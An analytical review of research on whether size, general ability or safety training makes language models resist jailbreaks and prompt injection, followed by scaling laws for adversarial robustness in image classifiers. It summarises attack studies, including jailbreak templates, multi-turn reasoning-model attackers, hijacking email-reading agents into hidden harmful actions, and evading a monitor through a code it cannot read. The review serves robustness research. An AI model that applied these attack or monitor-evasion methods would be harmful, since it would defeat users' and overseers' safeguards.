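There are reasons to doubt the forecast. It treats a person as equivalent to a language model with some benchmark score, but exam questions measure human cunning only roughly. People also work in groups, share successful prompts and use tools, including other language models, so a human attacker's ability is not really fixed. As scores approach 100%, the logit scale turns tiny differences into large gaps, so mistakes in the answer key could affect the measured gap as much as real differences in ability do.

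### Size within the Llama and Qwen families

Models from different developers differ in more than ability, and comparing models within one family removes some of those other differences. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models, including three sizes each from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. Each model first received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak templates. Another model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

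The table gives attack success rates for ten of the models. The last column subtracts replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, as a check on the judge's errors.

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With templates | With templates, minus unclear replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
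| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

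In both families, the templates' success rate falls steeply as model size increases. It was also low for two closed Google models of undisclosed size, Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (9.4%).

The templates appear to harm small models much more, adding 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and only 11 for the largest. But the small model also started from a higher rate. Measured in odds, the templates made success about 18 times as likely for the smallest Qwen model and 8 times for the largest, and for all twelve models the factor was between 5.7 and 18.1. The average difference between small and large models was modest to begin with, and it nearly disappears if the judge wrongly counted 1% of harmless replies as successes and missed 10% of real ones. (Pal assumed these error rates and did not measure them.)

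This complicates the argument about recognizing intent. If larger models were much better at recognizing disguised requests, the templates should have raised their odds of failure much less. Most of their advantage was already present with plainly worded requests. They seem to start with a larger margin of safety, which the templates reduce about as much as they do in small models.

#### Exceptions and judge error

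Two models depart clearly from the trend. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had less than half the attack success rate of Llama-3.2-3B and was also much more resistant than the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Mixtral-8x7B was far less resistant than the dense models of about 70 billion parameters. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 13 billion of 47 billion. Its result is roughly what one would expect from the number of parameters it uses. But Mixtral is also the oldest model in the study, so weaker safety training could explain its result equally well. The mixture-of-experts design is probably not the cause, since DeepSeek-V3 has it too and was among the most resistant models.

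Pal also compared the internal activity of Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B on examples of refusal and of compliance. Without templates, the average values for the two kinds of example were 6.8 standard deviations apart in Phi-3.5-mini and 1.6 in the Qwen model. With templates, the separation fell to 4.0 in Phi-3.5-mini and almost disappeared in the Qwen model, at 0.4. This fits the idea that a more able model applies its rules more consistently, but it is weak evidence that ability is the reason, because there were only two models and they differ in size, design and training.

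The judge's errors are a larger problem, because it was least reliable on the most vulnerable models. One person checked about 80 replies from each model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, that person's agreement with the judge fell from 0.91 for the best models to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Nearly a third of that model's replies were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, and a judge may mistake a confused reply containing harmful fragments for real help.

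Subtracting every unclear reply is the harshest way to correct for this, and it still leaves large models harder to attack. Small models other than Phi-3.5-mini average about 40%, and large ones about 16%. But the gradual decline within families mostly disappears. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same rate despite a fourteenfold difference in size, and the two small Llama models differ by less than five points. The remaining drop is between models of up to 7 billion parameters and models of 70 billion or more.

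That drop coincides with a change in how Pal ran the models. Pal ran the small ones in compressed form on a free cloud computer, while outside companies hosted the large ones, perhaps with their own filters. The settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words also differed. The Llama comparison is weaker still because its small models belong to a later generation than its large one. Pal did not run the same model both ways, which would have shown how much the hosting matters.

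Earlier studies found different effects of size, as Pal acknowledges. HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, showed no link between size and robustness within families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In a study of models derived from DeepSeek's, the attack's success rate rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. It used an automatic search for text that breaks the model, whereas Pal used fixed templates. Pal's small models were also mostly smaller than HarmBench's. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that very small models are much easier to break with ready-made jailbreaks.

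### Whether ability is the cause

Panfilov and colleagues' curve has a similar problem. It predicts success against a fixed target, so the gap changes only when the attacker changes. A steep curve for one target therefore shows that better attackers succeed more often. Showing that better targets resist more requires comparing different targets, which differ in more than ability. Newer and more able models tend to come from developers with more money, more experience of earlier jailbreaks and more safety training, and MMLU-Pro scores may partly be a proxy for these advantages.

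The most able targets outranked every attacker in the experiment, so all their measurements come from the negative side of the gap. Any prediction of how they would fare against an equal or better attacker is an extrapolation. Low attack success against them could be due to the attackers' weakness, the targets' ability or unusually thorough safety training.

Some of Pal's results suggest that safety training affects robustness separately from general ability. For ten of the twelve models, templates worked better for requests about cybercrime and fraud than for requests about misinformation or topics close to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 88% of the cybercrime requests and 54% of the weapons-related ones. A model's general ability is the same for every request, so ability alone does not easily explain the difference. Developers may have covered some topics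 more thoroughly in safety training, but some requests may also be more obviously harmful or easier for the judge to score.

A different kind of attack can also change which models look safest. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models hold conversations of ten turns with nine targets and try to talk them into answering 70 harmful requests. Three other models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and only the top score counted as success. The targets' rates were as follows, for the models that the paper discusses individually:

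| Target | Requests that received the top harm score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Pal's, because each target had to withstand four attackers for ten turns, but the order of the models is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted Pal's templates better than Llama-3.1-70B did, but were much more vulnerable than Llama in conversation. Llama came second in conversation even though it is older and generally less able than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would be unexpected if ability were the main influence.

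Claude 4 Sonnet fits the view that more able models are harder to attack, since it was one of the strongest models tested and the attackers got the top score on only two requests. But its developer, Anthropic, had also put a lot of work into safety training. To separate the effect of ability from that of safety training, researchers would need to compare models of different ability that had all received the same safety training. Neither Panfilov and colleagues nor Hagendorff and colleagues did this.

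### Better models as attackers

Even if ability protects a model, the amount of protection depends on how able the attacker is. A released model stays the same until its developer updates it, while the models available to attack it keep improving. In the earlier example, a target with a score of 0.80 faced an attacker with a score of 0.62, and the illustrative curve gave the attacker a 21% success rate. If someone later attacks the same target with a model that scores 0.80, the rate rises to 50%, and with one that scores 0.88 it rises to 71%.

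Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for the possibility that each generation of reasoning models could undermine the safety of earlier ones. Their attackers needed only a written instruction at the start, with no extra training and no human help during the conversation. When the researchers gave the harmful requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target produced the top harm score for only about 4% of them. With the conversations, at least one attacker got the top score from at least one target on 68 of the 70 requests, which is how the paper arrives at its overall success rate of 97%. That rate far overstates the danger of a typical pairing of attacker and target.

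Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 is a capable model, but it often revealed its strategy to the target or dropped its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after it had succeeded. So a model can be good at academic questions and poor at attacking, at least with simple instructions. Someone willing to train a model could probably correct such failures, so these results may understate what the same models could do.

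A developer can respond by updating a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Even for hosted models, the advantage depends on staying ahead of the attackers. If targets and attackers improve at the same rate, the gap between them and the predicted success rate of attacks stay the same. Extra computing power might also change the balance, and Howe and colleagues found that attacks gained more from it than adversarial training did.

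Attackers may not need to catch up in general ability either. The 2024 survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes attacker models with only 1 billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. A model of that size would score far below its targets on a benchmark like MMLU-Pro, so the curve would predict that its attacks almost always fail. Like the Go adversary, these attackers became strong by practicing one task, and a measure of general ability largely misses that kind of strength.

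## The view that training decides robustness more than size or ability

Training for the specific task may matter as much for defenders as it did for those small attacker models. On this view, a model resists attack mainly because its developer trained it to, and its size and general ability are poor predictors of how well it will resist.

Pretraining does not reward a model for refusing harmful requests or for ignoring instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. Developers teach these behaviors later, through safety training, and many add safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. If these later steps decide robustness, equally able models from different developers should differ widely in how hard they are to attack, and a developer should be able to make a model much more robust without making it more able. If ability decides robustness, equally able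 models should be about equally hard to attack.

### A public competition in prompt injection

Much of the evidence comes from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. The models were working as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action, such as marking a contract deadline notice as read, and gave the user no hint of it.

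The attackers had the unusual advantages of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. The organizers asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the results apply to the models and not to the products built on them.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

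### Ability compared with model family

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the more able models were broken slightly less often. With only 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about three times in ten.

Models of similar ability differed a lot in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within families, the more able model was more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more able and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its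 ability.

An earlier competition on the same platform also supports this view. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. Gray Swan, the company that ran both events, reports success rates of 1.47% to 6.49%. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable ability but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more robust. This is one of the few size comparisons in either competition, because most developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts.

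The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used the earlier competition's data to compare GPQA scores with resistance to a selected set of attacks. The R-squared was 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Squaring the 2026 correlation gives almost the same number.

Two weak correlations are not enough to show that ability is unimportant. For 13 models and a correlation of −0.31, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with a fairly strong protective effect. The competitions also covered a narrow range of ability, since nearly all the models were among the best available at the time. Size could matter a great deal over a wider range, as it seemed to in Pal's tests, even if its effect is hard to detect among leading models.

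No one measured the training recipes either. Dziemian and colleagues infer the recipes' importance from the differences in robustness that ability does not explain, but model families also differ in other ways. The test settings varied too, since the organizers turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 kept it.

Attackers chose their own targets, making 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Opus 4.5. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few skilled attackers could have shifted the results. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. Uneven effort could explain some of the small differences between models, but probably not a seventeenfold difference.

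The result for Meta's SecAlign-70B does not fit the training view well. The model was trained with SecAlign, a published method for making models resist prompt injection, but it still ranked among the open-weight models (those anyone can download), which were generally less robust. The competition did not include the same model without that training, so the training may have helped a lot or hardly at all.

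### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two new ones. 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B.

Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. If each model had its own peculiar weaknesses, attacks should have transferred about equally badly in both directions. The models seem to share weaknesses, with the more robust models lacking the ones that are easier to exploit. Robustness does not follow ability closely, since 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

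Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the asymmetry. The attacks on Opus 4.5 came from the few scenarios in which anyone had beaten it, and those may have been the easiest for an attacker. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked against, so a single trial is a noisy test.

Only 16% of the attacks worked on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model because 344 of the attacks had been chosen for working on it. Even if all 344 worked again, excluding them would lower its rate only to about 37%. One generation of development therefore made a large difference, but Gemini 3 Pro had both more ability and newer training, so either could explain the result.

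### What a small success rate means

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5%, 200 attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, eight attempts give a 51% chance. The difference helps a defender if each attempt costs the attacker money or risks detection, but it helps much less if the attacker can plant the same text on thousands of web pages.

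Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn, and one good idea can raise the success rate of later attempts. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working strategy and reused it. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

When scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are, repeated attempts break fewer of them than the average success rate suggests, because repeating an attack is useless in a scenario where it never works. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. Overall, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If they had been independent and equally likely to work, the attacker should have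 broken about nine scenarios, but it broke only one. All of the roughly 15 successes were in that scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. In 40 coding scenarios, the overall success rate was similar, at 0.56%, and the attacker broke 13 scenarios when the same assumptions predicted about 27.

An older model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The formula is therefore roughly accurate for a few attempts but inaccurate for hundreds. For somebody running an agent, the average rate matters less than whether their own setup resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded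 or the 13 where they failed.

### Mid-sized models in JailBound

Open-weight models have published sizes, so they allow a more direct test of whether larger models are more robust. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 46 models, most of them open, from 13 families. With full access to each open model, they adjusted a harmful prompt until the model was more likely to answer than refuse, then turned the result back into ordinary text. The table gives success rates for the stronger version of the attack, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

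| Family | Success rate by size |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 38%, 1.5B: 20%, 3B: 51%, 7B: 58%, 14B: 72%, 32B: 26% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 28%, 4B: 52%, 9B: 72%, 27B: 45%, 35B: 33% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 24%, 4B: 46%, 9B: 60%, 12B: 65%, 27B: 37% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 31%, 3B: 45%, 8B: 61%, 11B: 65% |
| Vicuna | 7B: 54%, 13B: 58%, 33B: 63% |

In the first three families, a mid-sized model was the most vulnerable. In the Llama and Vicuna families, the rate kept rising up to the largest model tested. Pal, by contrast, found that ready-made templates worked best on the smallest models.

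Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity might affect both how well it follows a complicated attack and how well it recognizes a harmful purpose. A mid-sized model could then follow the attack but fail to recognize its purpose. They did not test this idea, and they warn against concluding that vulnerability peaks at any specific size.

The peaks may not reflect the models alone. Wu and colleagues compared their attack methods on Qwen2.5-14B and used a modified version of it to write the starting prompts, so the attack may suit that model unusually well. That would not explain the peaks in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

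Results from a second test are harder to reconcile with the table. When Wu and colleagues tried attacks made on Qwen2.5-14B against the rest of that family, the 32-billion model was the most vulnerable, at 48%, and the smaller ones ranged from 29% to 41%. Its 26% under direct attack may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a model that is hard to break. The experiment is good evidence that robustness does not rise steadily with size, but much weaker evidence for a peak in the middle.

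### Changing robustness while ability stays the same

The most direct support for the training view would come from changing a model's defenses without changing its ability. Adding safeguards outside the model comes close to this. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded. With one filter to detect injected instructions and another to block dangerous actions, none succeeded. The attackers may not have had a chance to adapt to those filters, so a success rate of zero is probably too low.

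The same system card shows how much the ranking of models can depend on the task. The first column of figures gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts in a newer round of the Gray Swan competition, which had 28 new scenarios. The other columns give the share of attempts that succeeded. All four models used step-by-step reasoning and had no extra safeguards.

| Model | New competition round | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
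| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 and was more robust in two of the four tests, but it was about 30 times as vulnerable in the browser. Ability alone doesn't easily explain both results, but training that covered some situations better than others could. However, the coding attacker had practiced on earlier models, which may have made the newer ones look more robust than they are.

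Other developers' models give mixed evidence. In the new competition round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about as vulnerable as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.0% and 20.8% within 15 attempts). The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were less able and more vulnerable than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic took these measurements of its competitors' models, which may have had extra safeguards running that would have favored them. The laboratories that took part in the earlier competition received the successful attacks on their own models and could have trained against similar ones.

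Government testers have found equally large differences in how long it takes to jailbreak a system. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. An expert took 10 minutes to find one in one system and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Jailbreaks for other subjects often took much less time to find in the same model, probably because its developer had concentrated the defenses on biology.

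The Institute also describes how greater ability can make a system easier to attack. A user can evade a weaker monitoring model by communicating with the main model in a language or code that the monitor cannot read. A developer creates this weakness by improving the main model without improving the monitor.

### Whether large developers can buy robustness

Someone who expects scale to bring robustness could accept most of this and reply that scale helps indirectly, because a company that can pay for a frontier model can also pay for red-teamers, safety training and constant monitoring. The AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them.

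*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, suggests that resources alone are not enough to make a model robust. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The attacks used known techniques, so a skilled attacker might do better against any of the four.

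FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. But Google has at least as much money as Anthropic or OpenAI, and its model was still easy to break. Money seems to make strong defenses possible, but whether a company builds them depends on its priorities.

Scale could also help if safety training works better on more capable models. Within the Claude 4.5, Nova and GPT-5.6 families, the more capable models were harder to attack, which fits that idea because models from one developer probably receive similar training. But developers may put more work into protecting their best models, which would produce the same pattern.

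The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, as the AI Security Institute notes, so smaller companies can later match what only the richest could build before. If the direct explanation were right and ability itself made models robust, these later models would be just as hard to attack. If the indirect explanation were right and the protection came from the first developers' spending on safety, later models would have it only if their own developers paid for it too.

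## How much robustness compute buys in image classifiers

Outsiders can measure how compute affects robustness more easily in image classifiers than in language models, whose developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety training. Nearly all the effort that makes a classifier robust goes into adversarial training. Researchers can count the operations it takes, and a public leaderboard tests the trained classifiers with the same attacks. Two groups have fitted scaling laws to such measurements. Both found that more compute improves robustness, but so slowly that compute alone is unlikely to make classifiers robust.

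### What the extra compute pays for

Adversarial training requires a new attack on every training image. On CIFAR-10, the attack can change all of an image's color values at once, so thousands of changes of at most 8/255 each can add up to a large effect on the network's output.

The usual way to search for the most harmful change is a method called projected gradient descent. It starts from a small random change δ and repeats the step

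δ ← clip(δ + a · sign(g))

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each color value, the sign of g shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The step size is a, and "clip" pulls back any value that has moved by more than 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 for every training picture.

These attack steps account for most of the compute in adversarial training, which uses nine times as much as ordinary training. Compute can be counted in forward passes, in each of which the network processes a picture once. Ordinary training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and uses as much compute as about two forward passes, so an ordinary step is equivalent to three. Each attack step needs one forward pass and a backward pass equivalent to only about one more, because it computes gradients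 only for the picture. Ten attack steps are equivalent to 20 forward passes. Another forward pass records the network's output on the unaltered picture, and training on both versions of the picture adds six, for a total of 27, compared with three for ordinary training.

### The record on CIFAR-10

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments to 71% in 2023. Over that period, researchers moved to larger networks and much more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and by 2023 the leading methods added up to 50 million more made by image generators.

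In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a network of 366 million parameters trained on 500 million pictures, some of them repeats. The highest score in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's 2026 review of the leaderboard, is 75.28%. The network with that score has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, plus an operation added after adversarial training to suppress small fluctuations in its internal signals. The latest gain of about 1.6 points therefore did not come from a larger network.

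The measured robustness may not be entirely real either, because an operation that suppresses small signals could leave a weakness in place but make it harder for the standard attacks to find. Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, invite adaptive attacks from outsiders because a defense can become too closely fitted to the standard attacks.

None of the 98 networks Bunzel counted for this test is from after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to larger images and models.

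Robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The network with the top robustness score labels 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier manages 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from the design, because most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks that scores only about 95 to 96% even with ordinary training.

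### Accuracy as a power of compute

Debenedetti and colleagues asked how far compute alone could raise robust accuracy. They trained 320 WideResNets, with 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic pictures. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and fitted the formula

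robust accuracy = C · (training compute)^0.01

where C is a constant. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy would improve to about 61.4%.

Raising accuracy from 71% to 80% would take (80/71)^100, or roughly 150,000, times as much compute. This figure is very sensitive to how the exponent is rounded. An exponent of 0.005 would make it 23 billion, and 0.015 would make it about 2,900. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy improves slowly with compute, but it can't be used to estimate the compute needed to reach 80%.

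By the formula, the past rise from 44% to 71% would have required about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much compute if compute alone had changed, so most of the improvement must have come from better data and methods. Debenedetti and colleagues' own runs support this. The use of synthetic images, the loss function and the number of parameters were among the choices that best predicted a network's robustness. Networks trained on synthetic images also gained more from extra compute.

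There are other reasons not to extrapolate far. The runs covered only about a hundredfold range of compute, and the formula accounts for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.76). The most robust of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, well below the record at the time. The team also repeated a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58% but got 59.92%, and could not find the reason. They suspect that such methods depend on small details of the training setup. If so, the formula leaves out details that cause some of the differences between networks.

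### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs and modeled the loss instead of the accuracy. They fitted their scaling laws using networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is a statistical estimate of how much a set of synthetic images differs from real ones. An FID of 0 means no measurable difference, and their generators' scores ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

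Their main formula is

L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and A is a constant. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is a floor that neither can lower. Data quality enters through B and E, and the floor is

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Perfect synthetic data would give a floor of 0.48, and the best generator gives 0.56.

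Applied to the network that reached 73.71%, with the best generator's data quality, the formula gives 0.059 for the size term, 0.075 for the data term and 0.561 for the floor, or 0.695 in total. About four fifths of the predicted loss is therefore the floor. A second fitted formula converts loss to accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This gives 73.7%, almost exactly the measured result, although the formula was fitted to a slightly weaker attack that typically leaves accuracy about one point higher.

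With an infinitely large network and unlimited data, robust accuracy would level off at about 84% using the best generator's pictures and just under 90% using perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is roughly 700 million times the 1.4 × 10²¹ or so operations their best network used.

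Robustness also improved without extra compute. According to the scaling laws, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same compute, reached 71.59%, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%. By Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, getting the same gain by scaling up alone would take about three and a half times the compute.

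### How far apart the two forecasts are

The first formula has no ceiling, so it can describe only a limited range of compute. If it held indefinitely, a classifier starting from 71% would pass 100%, which is impossible, after its compute had grown about 750 trillion times. In the second formula, if the developer divides compute sensibly between network size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so each gain is smaller than the last.

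The table shows how much compute each formula requires to raise robust accuracy from 71% to 80%.

| Formula | Assumption | Increase in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Exponent of 0.005 | 23 billion times |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Exponent of 0.01 | 150,000 times |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Exponent of 0.015 | 2,900 times |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Best synthetic data (ceiling of 84%) | 36,000 times |
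| Bartoldson and colleagues | Perfect synthetic data (ceiling of 90%) | 260 times |

With the data that generators could produce, the two forecasts agree within the rounding of the first exponent. Data quality matters more than the choice between the two formulas' central estimates. Perfect images would cut the required compute by a factor of about 140.

The ceiling is an extrapolation, since no network in these experiments got above 74% and no generator was perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, whose loss floor of 0.52 for perfect data implies an accuracy ceiling of about 87%, and a plain power law with no floor. For one of the better generators and 10²⁵ operations, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy, while the two formulas with floors predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63, or about 79 to 80% accuracy. The predictions therefore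 depend heavily on whether a floor is assumed, and the training runs alone are weak evidence for its exact height.

### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some of the test images had no right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the 8/255 limit often change what a picture shows, which the limit is supposed to prevent. In one example, people took an altered picture of a horse for a different animal, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer.

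To estimate how often this happens, the team took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best network mislabeled under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the altered pictures, and the three people also labeled the originals. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions. If people labeled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

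The team classed an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four labelers labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labelers chose the same wrong label, which suggests that the attack had made the picture resemble another object. The rest were too ambiguous for people to recognize.

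Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures can explain why nobody should expect 100% on this benchmark, but not why networks do so much worse than people.

The attack was designed to fool the network, and the people only saw the results, so the human score does not measure human robustness in the usual sense. An attack optimized against human vision might fool people more often, though nobody can compute the gradient of a person's errors. The score also comes from only three labelers on one research team, and it is an upper estimate because of the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures.

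The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling of 89.8% is suggestive, but it may be partly luck, since the more complicated formula puts the ceiling three points lower. The number of invalid pictures also depends on the network under attack. An ordinary network usually fails after changes that mean nothing to a person, while fooling a robust one more often requires changing what the picture appears to show. As networks become more robust, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore come from invalid pictures in the benchmark.

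Invalid pictures can get into the training data too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training picture labeled "horse" that looked like a dog after the ten attack steps. Adversarial training then penalizes the network for giving the answer a person might give. Filtering out such pictures could help, but the team did not test this.

### Larger models in tests without an adaptive attacker

A more recent experiment seems to show a much larger benefit from scale. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models, which had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their formula for the average attack success rate, in percent, is

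attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

This gives a rate of 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data.

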